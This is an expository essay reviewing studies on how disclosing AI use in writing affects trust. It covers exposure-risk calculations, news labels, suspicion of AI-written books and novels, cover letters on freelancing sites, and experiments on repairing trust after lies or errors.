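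| Trust lost through exposure (invented) | Professor, d = 16% | Firm, d = 18% | Designer, d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 60% | 67% |
| 40% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| 60% | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| 100% | 16% | 18% | 20% |

The last row matters most because it applies however much trust a designer would lose if exposed. Even if they would lose all of it, a designer who cares only about trust has no reason to disclose unless the chance of exposure is above 20%.

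AI use is exposed only if somebody checks the text, the detector catches it, and the reader hears about it. If people check one text in five with a detector that catches 97% of generated texts, as the best ones do, and always publicise what they find, the chance of exposure, p, is 0.2 × 97%, or 19.4%, and the designer should still stay silent. A perfect detector would raise p only to 20%, so more checking would raise it much more than better software, at least for fully generated text. Detectors miss more of the text that AI has only polished, so p is lower for such text.

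Unreliable detectors lower e as well as p, which further weakens the incentive. If readers know that a detector often flags the work of people who did not use AI, they have reason to doubt a true accusation, and a guilty author can deny it. Schilke and Reimann suggest that employers who require disclosure should enforce the rule strictly, for example with detectors, because the threat of exposure can motivate people to comply. The formula supports this only where the detectors are good and employers use them often.

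The calculation changes for someone who publishes regularly. If each text has a 5% chance of exposure and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one exposure in n texts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes one half at the fourteenth text. With e at 40%, the designer would then do better to disclose from the start, provided that the 20% loss from disclosure occurs only once and not with every job. A daily newspaper would reach that point within weeks. The incentive to disclose is weaker than this suggests, because a silent author keeps full trust until exposed and may be able to start again under a new name.

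Silence also carries a penalty if readers are already suspicious. If the designer's clients were as suspicious as the people whom Zhu and Molnar told that AI might have written an email, staying silent would bring about a fifth of the penalty for admitting AI use, or 4%, even without exposure. The break-even chance of exposure would then fall from 50% to about 44%. If the clients assumed that every designer used AI, admitting it would carry no penalty.

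*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) summarises *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study by Akpinar and colleagues of how readers judge research abstracts. Readers who saw no disclosure speculated about where the text had come from, whereas disclosure removed that uncertainty and increased trust. Readers still gave the lowest scores for trust and quality to abstracts they believed a model had written entirely.

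However, a partial admission may not be believed. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up some of their own money to punish people who had used language models, and punished heavier users more. They punished self-reported low use more harshly than low use they could observe, presumably because anyone can claim low use.

Many people seem to have reached the conclusion the formula suggests. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, cites earlier research in which workers worried about how others would judge them and hid their use of AI. The formula does not account for authors who may disclose simply because they don't want to mislead readers.

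### Wording and detail

If the penalty came from a misunderstanding, better wording could remove it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found some evidence of this in two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true, and rated either each one's accuracy or their willingness to share it. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label marking a headline as false. The effect was about the same whether a person or ChatGPT had written the headline.

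When headlines had no labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the journalists' originals on a six-point scale. Labelling ChatGPT's headlines lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points, to about the level of unlabelled human headlines.

In the second experiment, in the United States and Britain, some participants read a definition of "AI-generated". The label had no significant effect when they read that AI had only improved a journalist's text, or had written a first draft from sources a journalist supplied. It lowered ratings when they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and by about as much among participants who read no definition. Readers apparently assume that "AI-generated" means fully automated unless told otherwise.

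Schilke and Reimann found the opposite for people at work. Trust still fell when the person said that AI had only done the proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when evaluators already knew about the AI. Raj, Berg and Seamans also failed to reduce the penalty for creative writing by presenting the AI as a collaborator or giving it human qualities.

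Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what participants were judging. People rating a headline want to know whether it is true, and a journalist's involvement is relevant to that. When they rate a professor or a novelist, they may care more about whether that person did the work themselves, and even if the AI's role is described more mildly, they still learn that the person did not do all of it.

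Giving readers something they can check may also help. In Toff and Simon's experiment, some articles ended with a list of links to the news reports that the AI had drawn on. The AI label lowered trust mainly when this list was missing. The list on its own did not significantly increase trust, so it seems to have offset the label's damage without making the organisation more trusted in general. Real sources that support an article are also harder for a careless publisher to supply than a promise of human review.

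Disclosing more detail about the process can backfire. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), people read three sets of four short news articles, each set from a different invented outlet. The first set carried no disclosure. In the other two, one group saw a single line about AI, and another saw a paragraph that described the AI's tasks, stated that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

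| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source people paid a token to see | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which people would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The fall in trust with detailed disclosure came entirely from lifestyle articles, and the overall fall in subscriptions just missed statistical significance. Only 34 people remained in the analysis, and all of them saw the undisclosed articles first, so boredom or practice may explain some of the differences. Eight people said they had spent a token because they had reached the last article.

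If trust means relying on a text without checking it, the extra source-checking means that even the single-line disclosure reduced trust. But participants mostly said they checked because the topic interested them. Disclosure may also benefit readers if it prompts them to look at the sources, whatever its effect on the outlet's ratings.

Twenty-two of the 34 participants preferred the detailed disclosure, which had made people less willing to subscribe. Fifteen suggested a compromise, a short notice that readers could open for more detail, but the experiment did not test this. Prajod and colleagues had excluded another six participants for missing or not reading the disclosure in at least one session, even though it was at the top of the article and they had been told to read it. Ordinary readers probably miss disclosures far more often, so a real label would lower average trust less than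 these experiments suggest, but it would also inform fewer people.

Labeling a message as AI-generated does not always make it less persuasive, even when readers believe the label. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed policy arguments to 1,601 Americans. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Readers can weigh the reasons in an argument without trusting whoever wrote it. Labels that warn of possible harm may work better. According to a review of earlier studies in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels about how a post was made and labels warning that it might mislead both reduced belief in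 misleading posts, but the warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing them.

### Learning of AI use after reading

Readers often learn that an author used AI only after they have formed an impression of the author. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) recreated this situation with 261 people in Japan. Participants each read four texts and rated the author of each. They were then told that AI had generated or edited a percentage of the sentences, which were highlighted on the screen, and rated the author again. The percentage was random and fictitious, since OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all the texts.

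The higher the stated percentage of AI contribution, the further ratings fell for trustworthiness, competence, caring and likability. Trust fell most for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital. One participant, told that AI had contributed 10% of an apology, wrote: "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere." Participants were more forgiving when AI seemed to have a supporting role. In 183 of the 929 comments that gave reasons, participants called the use of AI appropriate or said that it had not changed their impression, mostly where the stated share was below half.

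The design resembles exposure more than disclosure, because the researchers revealed the AI use and the author never admitted it. Asking the same questions before and after the revelation also encourages people to change their answers. The comparison between percentages is more reliable than the size of the average fall, since everyone went through the same procedure.

### Whether the penalty will fade

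People may stop minding AI once everybody uses it, though Schilke and Reimann found little sign of this among individuals. Admitting the use of AI reduced trust less among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate, but familiarity with AI and frequent use made no difference. Nakano and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who rated their own AI skills highly were more tolerant.

The clearest evidence that the penalty fades comes from programmers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) tested professionals, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code, and found no penalty when the author of the code disclosed AI help. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one in an earlier study by Gai and colleagues, in which only 41% of reviewers had adopted AI. Even in that study, reviewers who used AI themselves imposed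 practically no penalty.

This fits the legitimacy explanation, since using AI is no longer unusual in programming. But reviewers can read and test code, so they depend less on the author's word than newspaper readers do. The disclosure also named a human author who remained responsible for the code. Programmers may have stopped penalising AI use for reasons that do not apply to news or personal letters.

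Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites recent studies that found penalties for admitting AI use in news, and one in advertising that found both positive and negative effects. It also notes that the studies it reviews used only American, Dutch and British samples. Comparing occupations is a weak test of whether the penalty fades with longer use, because occupations differ in many ways besides how long people have used AI.

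### Whether the penalty is fair

Readers who cannot check a text have good reason to use any clue to its reliability, so it isn't necessarily prejudice when they rate the same text lower after learning that AI was involved. Based on Russell and colleagues' check of newspaper articles, a reader who knows only that AI wrote an article should lower their estimate of the chance that it contains no invented claims from 95% to 59%. By comparison, a fall of under three points for a labelled headline looks too small.

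But almost none of those newspapers had disclosed their use of AI, and a publisher that does may also check its articles more carefully. If so, readers who apply the average error rate to a publisher that discloses are blaming it for other publishers' mistakes. Nobody has yet compared the accuracy of disclosed and undisclosed AI articles on a useful scale, partly because so few publishers disclose.

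A fair penalty should at least fall more heavily on false items than on true ones. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments it was similar for both, so the label did not help readers tell true from false. *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), a press release about a study in the journal JCOM, reports that AI labels on social media posts about science made true information less credible and false claims more credible. The penalty is easier to defend for an apology or a thank-you letter, because much of what the reader values is the effort, which AI may have replaced.

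### A reputation for candour

In almost all of these experiments, participants encounter an unfamiliar source only once. Toff and Simon invented their news organisation, as did Prajod and colleagues. A publisher that disclosed every use of AI for years might benefit in a way that a one-off experiment cannot detect, because its readers could take the absence of a label as a sign that a person wrote the article.

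Altay and Gilardi tested whether labelling some headlines as AI-generated would raise ratings of the unlabelled ones or trust in the news generally, and found no significant effect on either. But the headlines did not name a publisher, so participants could not credit one for the labelling.

Half of the participants in Prajod and colleagues' study said they would think well of an outlet that disclosed its use of AI, and two said that who made the disclosure mattered more than what it contained. Subscriptions still fell after the detailed version. Regular labels could build a reputation for candour, or they could remind readers of the AI with every article. In the second case, a loss like the designer's 20% would recur with each label, and publishing more would not make honesty less damaging than concealment.

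## How readers and buyers behave outside the laboratory

In most disclosure experiments, people lose nothing if they misjudge an author. Outside the laboratory, they decide whether to keep paying for a newspaper, buy a novel or hire the person who wrote a letter. These decisions show more directly whom people will rely on, but they are harder to interpret because people also choose by price, habit and taste.

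### A newspaper's readers after a lesson in doubt

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) used a short picture quiz to test how readers treat a trusted newspaper once they realise how hard fakes are to spot. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, invited its readers to take the quiz in February and March 2025. Of the 17,199 people who took part, 16,195 were subscribers. One of the researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works for the newspaper.

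The researchers randomly gave each person one of two quizzes. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair AI had generated. The other showed similar pairs of real photographs and asked which countries they came from. People answered 88.4% of the country questions correctly, but only 28% of the AI questions. Each question had four possible answers (left, right, both or neither), so random guessing would have scored 25%. More than a third of the people who took the AI quiz got all three questions wrong.

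The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, which was only about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6 because most people were already close to the maximum. It also lowered trust in every news source and social media platform on the list, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. People who took the other quiz rated the newspaper 2.91 out of 3 on average, and those who took the AI quiz rated it about 0.02 points lower.

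In the July 2026 slides, the overall fall in trust is 0.05 standard deviations, half the figure in the working paper of the same title by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025). The two figures may describe different measures, since the regression results in the slides work out at about 0.06 for the newspaper alone and 0.09 for an index of all six sources.

Although readers said they trusted the newspaper slightly less, they used it more. The researchers could link about 6,000 participants to their activity on the website. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than other participants, or about one extra visit for every three readers. The difference shrank over the following weeks and was no longer statistically significant after the fifth day. The increase came from heavy readers, who already averaged more than 11 visits a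 day, while light readers did not change their habits.

Five months later, about 3% of the AI quiz group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with 4% of the other group, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. The researchers calculate that keeping subscribers at this rate would bring in €456,000 a year. But the difference amounts to around 35 people in a group of about 3,000, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 points.

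The trial's registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), listed browsing and subscriptions as main outcomes in advance, so the researchers did not pick them after seeing the results, but it did not specify five months as the period to examine. The gap in subscriptions was smaller and not statistically significant after two months, and it grew later, even though the extra visits had faded by then. This timing makes the result somewhat harder to explain, though it is possible if the quiz affected a decision that subscribers make only occasionally.

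A follow-up survey in February 2026 found no significant effect on concern or on trust in any of the sources. It covered a different sample of 1,683 people, so it does not show how the original participants' views changed, but it was precise enough to rule out a rise in concern close to the size of the first. The effect on attitudes probably faded, much as the effects of warnings disappeared within a week in the American experiment by Hoes and colleagues.

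### Why a less trusted newspaper can gain readers

Campante and colleagues use a simple model to explain how trust can fall while use rises. Readers want accurate information, and every outlet makes errors, which the model measures by their variance (roughly, the average squared error). Generative AI adds an amount Δ to every outlet's variance. A careful outlet can check its material and limit the addition to αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. It still becomes less reliable, but its rivals' reliability falls more, so demand for it can rise.

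An invented example shows how careful the outlet has to be. Suppose a newspaper has a variance of 1 and a rival website has a variance of 2. Readers rely on each in inverse proportion to its variance, which is the standard way to combine independent estimates, so the newspaper gets two thirds of their reliance. If AI adds 2 to both variances, they become 3 and 4, and the newspaper's share falls to 57%. If the newspaper keeps out three quarters of the new error, its variance rises only to 1.5 and its share rises to 73%. With this rule, the newspaper gains whenever

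α < newspaper's original variance ÷ rival's original variance,

which is one half here. An outlet that started out far better than its rivals has to keep out even more of the new error, because the same added error does proportionally more damage to a source that had little to begin with.

In extensions of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on keeping errors out, and they generally spend more as misinformation spreads. Trustworthy outlets can also charge higher prices. The reward for honest work would then grow even as readers became more suspicious of everything. This prediction is more hopeful than that of Akerlof's used-car market, where the good sellers leave, because readers in this model can recognise the better outlet.

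The experiment's results fit the model, but the experiment did not test the model's central assumption. The quiz gave readers no information about how well the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* checks its pictures, and the researchers did not measure whether readers thought its rivals had become less reliable by comparison. Trust in the newspaper and in social media platforms fell by similar amounts. Readers may also have come back for other reasons, such as enjoying the quiz, although the result was the same when the researchers left out visits to survey pages.

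The model helps explain why a survey about trust may not predict what people read. People can rate a newspaper by itself, but they have to compare it with the alternatives when they decide what to open. A reader who comes to doubt all news a little more may therefore spend more time with the source they doubt least.

The result applies mainly to people who already had such a source. About 94% of the participants were subscribers, all of them had chosen to take the quiz, and even among subscribers the increase in visits came from the heavy readers. The experiment does not show that doubt would lead new readers to the newspaper. It also used pictures, and readers might react differently to learning that they cannot recognise generated text.

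According to the registration for *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025), the newspaper planned a second trial for September 2025, with about 150,000 subscribers divided into three groups. One group would receive an email linking to an article and quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another would receive an email linking to an ordinary article, and the third would receive no email. The trial covers everyone on the mailing list, not just people who like quizzes, and the article teaches readers a skill instead of only showing them that they lack it. The registry lists the trial as completed, but neither the registry nor the slides from July 2026 include results.

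### Books that readers suspect

Amazon reviews show what readers suspect when no researcher has raised the subject. Victor Dibia collected 863 reviews of one to three stars, covering 78 bestsellers in eight categories, for *Is This Book AI-Generated?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored each review from 1 to 10 for how prominently the reviewer voiced suspicion that AI had written the book, and Dibia counted a score of 5 or more as suspicion. He judged 50 reviews himself without seeing the scores and agreed with the model on 49.

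The model flagged 38 reviews (4.4%) as accusing the author of using AI, but two of them made no such accusation. In one of those two, from 2018, the reviewer suspected that the author had not written the book personally. The share of all buyers who make the accusation is probably lower, because Dibia took the critical reviews that Amazon ranked as most helpful and deliberately included many one-star reviews.

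Three books about generative AI received 13 of the 38 flagged reviews. In their category, reviewers voiced suspicion in 35% of critical reviews, compared with 5.7% in gardening, the second-highest category.

In the 36 real accusations, reviewers pointed to the style of the prose in 8 and to shallow content in 7. They gave no evidence in 7, and in another 7 they cited something more concrete, such as an author who did not seem to exist or AI-generated images in a colouring book. In 4, they cited poor writing, such as bad grammar. The experienced readers in the study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer instead treated flawless grammar as a sign of AI, so an honest author can't escape suspicion just by making their grammar better or worse.

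Reviewers who complained strongly about shallow content were also more likely to suspect AI if the book was about AI or machine learning (13%) than if it was about history, gardening or self-help (4.4%). Books about AI may contain more generated text, but some reviewers were clearly guessing. Two of the accusations concerned books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Nobody knows how many of the other accusations were false, because the authorship of newer books is much harder to establish.

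Self-published books had an average suspicion score of 1.8, compared with 1.15 for books from established publishers. The extra suspicion could be sensible if more self-published books are generated, but it puts honest authors without a publisher at a disadvantage from the start.

It is less clear that the disadvantage affects sales. Books with at least one accusation had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7 for the rest, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The most frequently accused book averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews, although reviewers suspected AI in 9 of the 18 critical reviews that Dibia collected for it. Dibia concludes that average ratings can hide suspicion, but this book's rating may also mean that most buyers were satisfied and a few critics were not. The sample contains only bestsellers, so it would miss any book that suspicion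 had kept off the lists.

### Honest novelists in a crowded market

Sales records avoid this problem by including books that hardly sold. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched each novel to its daily sales. None of the novels came with a statement of whether AI had helped to write it.

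| Text detected as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Novels with no detected AI text earned about twice as much on average as those with more than 25%, counting advance orders and the first three months on sale. Buyers therefore favoured human writing to some extent even without labels. They may have noticed better books or followed authors they already knew. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a study by Reimers and Waldfogel, which found that books had lower ratings and weaker sales if an AI detector had flagged their previews.

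Despite this preference, the share of sales going to novels with more than 25% AI text rose from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. By then, these novels also made up 31% of new entries to the top 25 in each genre, as ranked within the sample.

Meanwhile, Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the revenue of novels with no AI text over the same period after release. In seven of eight genres, those released in 2025 earned less on average than those released in 2023. The exception was fantasy and horror, the genre that AI text reached latest and least, where average revenue rose by 35%. The researchers also report that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. This evidence is less convincing because much of the growth is built into the sample, which starts with the first books of 2023 and keeps adding new ones as the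 older ones age.

The decline may have other causes, since people can publish more novels without using AI, and revenue had risen in 2024 before it fell. If AI did contribute, it need not have done so by lowering trust. If twice as many acceptable novels competed for the same readers, the average author would earn less even if every reader trusted every book. Careful authors might then leave the market, as in Akerlof's argument, but because of competition rather than distrust. Greater honesty about who wrote each book would help them only if readers cared who wrote it.

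### Cover letters that stopped showing effort

Employers have a stronger reason than novel readers to care how much work went into a text. In *Making Talk Cheap*, the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where workers apply with a short letter and a price. The records cover 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

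Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker opening the job advert and applying, which averaged a minute and a half before ChatGPT. To measure how well each letter fitted the job, they had a language model answer nine questions about the letter, such as whether the worker had understood the task. The answers gave a score from 0 to 18, with extra weight on details specific to the job. Workers who pasted in an old letter almost unchanged got no credit for such details.

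Before ChatGPT, better application letters reflected more effort. When workers spent twice as long on an application, their letters scored about 0.4 points above their own usual standard. Employers apparently understood this. A letter one standard deviation better than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, when the average price was about $150. Employers were right to favor better letters, because hired workers who wrote them were more likely to finish the job and receive a five-star rating.

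| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for letters | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | None |
| Change in that chance for twice the effort, with equally good letters | +3.5 percentage points | +3.2 percentage points |

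Freelancer.com introduced its own AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. Letters written with it scored 11.9 on average, and those that took longer scored lower. The last row of the table shows that effort still predicted good work almost as well as before. Careful workers were still valuable, but employers could no longer identify them from their letters.

To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market, inferring each worker's ability and costs from the effort and prices in the data. They then simulated the same market without letters, so that employers could see only prices and background details, such as a worker's country and reputation on the website. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price alone. Workers in both the most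 able fifth and the most expensive fifth lost the most, at 24%.

Average wages fell by 5% in the simulation, and workers as a group were 4% worse off. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires. Employers, who are the buyers in this market, would therefore have little financial reason to restore the lost information, even though the best workers would benefit if they did.

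The simulation describes an extreme case. In practice, letters still had some influence on hiring in 2024, as the $15 in the table shows, so the actual losses were probably smaller. The simulation also infers ability partly from workers' effort on applications. It would therefore underrate a good programmer who dislikes writing letters, and who might have benefited from the change.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines how employers on the same website responded to the tool, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. After the launch, the link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. It also weakened for workers who had not used the tool. Employers could not see who had used it, so they discounted everyone's letters, as the pooling argument predicts. Experienced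 employers discounted them more than inexperienced ones did.

The website calculates a worker's reputation score from past reviews, and the link between this score and replies grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues suggest that this may favour established workers over newcomers, though they did not measure how newcomers fared. They found no change in overall hiring or wages. This is consistent with the simulation, because the tool was only one of several ways to write with AI, and five months may be too short for prices to adjust. Total hiring can also stay the same while different people get the jobs.

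### Known names and honest newcomers

On Freelancer.com and at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, people who had become less sure of what they saw relied more on sources with a track record. This helped the newspaper, which its readers already rated almost as highly as possible, and presumably also freelancers with many good reviews. An honest newcomer has no track record. Before ChatGPT, a newcomer could partly make up for this by spending two minutes on a cover letter, but now needs past jobs to get hired.

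The move towards known names also protects buyers less than it may seem to. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about workers apart from their letters and prices, including their reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. An employer who hires by reputation will therefore overlook many good newcomers and hire some mediocre regulars. A newspaper's name may be a much better guide to its articles than a freelancer's score is to their next piece of code, but the German experiment did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether readers chose well.

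Unlike employers, few book buyers voiced any suspicion, and generated novels sold in growing numbers. Employers adapted within a month and novel readers mostly did not, which makes sense because a bad programmer can ruin a project, while a bad novel wastes a few dollars and some evenings. Honest writers still lost ground in both markets. Doubt made it harder for careful applicants to stand out, and novelists had to compete with many more books, even where readers had no doubts.

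Newcomers can still show their quality, but doing so takes more time for everyone. In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live interviews and tests, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. Extra care with a letter may also help a little. Cui and colleagues found that workers who used the AI tool were more likely to get a job when they spent longer than usual editing the draft, though they may have spent longer on the jobs that suited them best.

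None of these studies tested whether disclosing AI use helps an honest seller, since the novels carried no disclosure and employers could not see who had used the tool. *Labor market signals* (2026) comes closest, finding that recruiters placed more value on good letters written by people once they learned that applicants were using language models. Doubt can therefore raise the reward for honest work by unknown writers too, if readers can tell which work is honest.

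## Experiments on repairing trust after a lie or an error

Readers have more reason to doubt a newspaper that has printed invented quotations than an honest newcomer. The newspaper can apologise, promise to do better, or say nothing and publish accurate articles until readers return. Publishers often do several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell what helped, but laboratory experiments can test each response separately.

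### Apologies, promises and good conduct

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a money game. In each round, the participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return, so the participant gained by passing only if the partner returned more than $6.

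The researchers scripted every decision of a fictitious partner, who returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Participants learned of these decisions even when they had kept their money. Only the handwritten messages varied. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a false assurance that the partner would return $12. Before round 3, some received an apology that began "I really screwed up", some a promise to return $9 every time, some both and some neither.

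The table shows how each message changed the share of people who passed their money, in percentage points. The figures come from a statistical model that the researchers fitted to the results.

| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in rounds 1 and 2 | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
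| Promise after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

Good conduct alone restored trust in a partner who had been selfish but had not lied. The model's long-run figures imply that about 89% of people would eventually pass their money to such a partner, compared with 52% if the partner had also lied. A promise greatly sped up the recovery, but its advantage had mostly gone by round 6, when people who had received no promise had seen the partner behave well three times. When the partner had lied, the same promise had little effect at first. The apology had no significant effect on trust, whether or not the partner had lied.

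Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers, but five rounds of good behaviour are limited evidence for that. The long-run gap of 37 points is a projection, with a margin of error from about 4 to 70 points. A counting model in which one lie weighs as much as many errors would also predict a large gap after a few rounds, but one that eventually closes. The game does show that selfish acts did far more damage when accompanied by lies, and that this damage outlasted several good acts.

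Some of that damage may have come from losing money rather than from being lied to. The lies worked at first, so on average 67% of deceived participants passed their $6 in the first two rounds, compared with 47% of the others. More of the deceived participants therefore lost money.

If the partner had been real, lying would have earned an extra $3.57 a round in the first two rounds and lost $2.53 a round in the next four. The initial gain of $7.14 would have disappeared after three more rounds, so lying would have been profitable only for someone who planned to leave early.

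The game also made trust easier to recover than it usually is online, because every participant had to watch the partner reform. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that trust is likely to recover less where people can leave.

The apology may have failed because it gave no explanation or compensation and did not mention the lies. *Is Trust for Sale?* notes that people may dismiss an apology as "cheap talk", especially when it does nothing to replace money they have lost. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) proposes that extensive apologies, compensation and changes to an organisation restore trust by making another breach seem unlikely. A publisher that hires a fact-checker gives readers more reason to expect improvement than one that only apologises.

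A promise has a similar advantage over a bare apology because it tells people what to expect, but breaking it can damage trust further. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper about robots that work with people, cites an experiment in which a robot promised to improve and then failed again. Trust fell more than when the robot had not responded to its first failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate. If people react similarly to publishers, a newspaper should not promise that an editor will check every article unless it has enough editors to do so.

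### Mistakes and deliberate wrongs

How people react to an apology may also depend on what the person did wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 students to imagine hiring an accountant and showed them a filmed job interview. The recruiter mentions an allegation that the applicant filed an incorrect tax return for a client in her last job. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. The applicant then either admitted fault, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

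When the allegation concerned her knowledge, an apology generally worked better than a denial. Students considered her more honest and were more willing to hire her and give her responsibility. When the allegation concerned her honesty, a denial worked better on all three measures.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to what people infer from a single act. People know that a competent accountant can make a mistake on a bad day, so they infer little about her ability from one mistake and take an apology as a sign that she will be more careful. But they assume that an honest accountant would never falsify a return, so if she admits to doing it once, they conclude that she is dishonest. Later honest work does little to change their minds, because dishonest people can also behave honestly when it suits them.

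Neither response repaired trust completely. *How Can It Be Made Right Again?* (Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger, 2022), a review of four decades of research, defines trust repair as any rise above the level just after the breach, and complete repair as a return to the level before it. After the applicant responded, the students trusted her more than people in a pilot study did straight after the allegation, but generally less than people in the pilot did before it. A finding that an apology "repairs trust" may therefore mean only that some of the lost trust returned.

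The students could not know whether the applicant was guilty. In a second experiment, with 444 students, a memo reported that an official investigation had found her either guilty or innocent. On average, students who learned that she was guilty trusted her more if she had apologised than if she had denied it. But when the wrong was deliberate, on most measures they trusted her hardly any less for having lied about it. This is understandable, since someone who already believes that an accountant falsified a return learns little more about her honesty from her denial, though Kim and colleagues call it irrational. The pattern still gives guilty people a reason to lie, because a denial might be believed, and if it isn't, they lose little more trust than they would by confessing.

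Other experiments on deliberate wrongs have produced conflicting results about which response is best. Fuoli et al. found that a company accused of corruption regained more trust by denying it than by apologising, despite strong evidence of guilt. In *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, an apology from an organisation repaired trust better than an excuse or a refusal to accept responsibility, because people found it more credible. According to Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, declining to comment is a poor choice in either case because it neither answers the accusation, as a denial would, nor suggests an intention to improve, as an apology would.

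Undisclosed AI use can look like a mistake or a deliberate wrong. If a chatbot invents a quotation and an editor misses it, the newspaper has been careless, and readers may accept an apology and a promise to check more thoroughly. If the newspaper publishes the article under the name of a reporter who does not exist, it has deliberately deceived readers. Many cases lie in between. A publisher that does not mention using AI has not lied, but it may know that readers assume a person wrote the article.

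The accountant filed the same incorrect return in both versions of the film, so the students' reactions depended on the explanation for it. A publisher therefore has an incentive to describe concealment as an oversight. Readers will find this hard to believe if the publisher has told them that people wrote all its articles. The publisher would then be like the partner who promised $12 and returned nothing.

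### When a news outlet retracts a story

Journalists often have to admit errors that readers have not noticed. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) tested how such an admission affects readers' beliefs and their trust in the outlet. They showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. They adapted the post from real reporting that the CBC and *The New York Times* later retracted.

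Participants then saw a second feed. For some, it contained a post in which the CBC said that its reporting "fell short of our standards". Others saw a critic's post asking why the outlet had relied on such an unreliable source. Some saw both posts, and some saw neither. The table compares each of the other groups with people who saw neither, on scales from 1 to 4.

| Posts in the second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
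|---|---|---|
| Retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Critic's question | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then critic's question | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Critic's question, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

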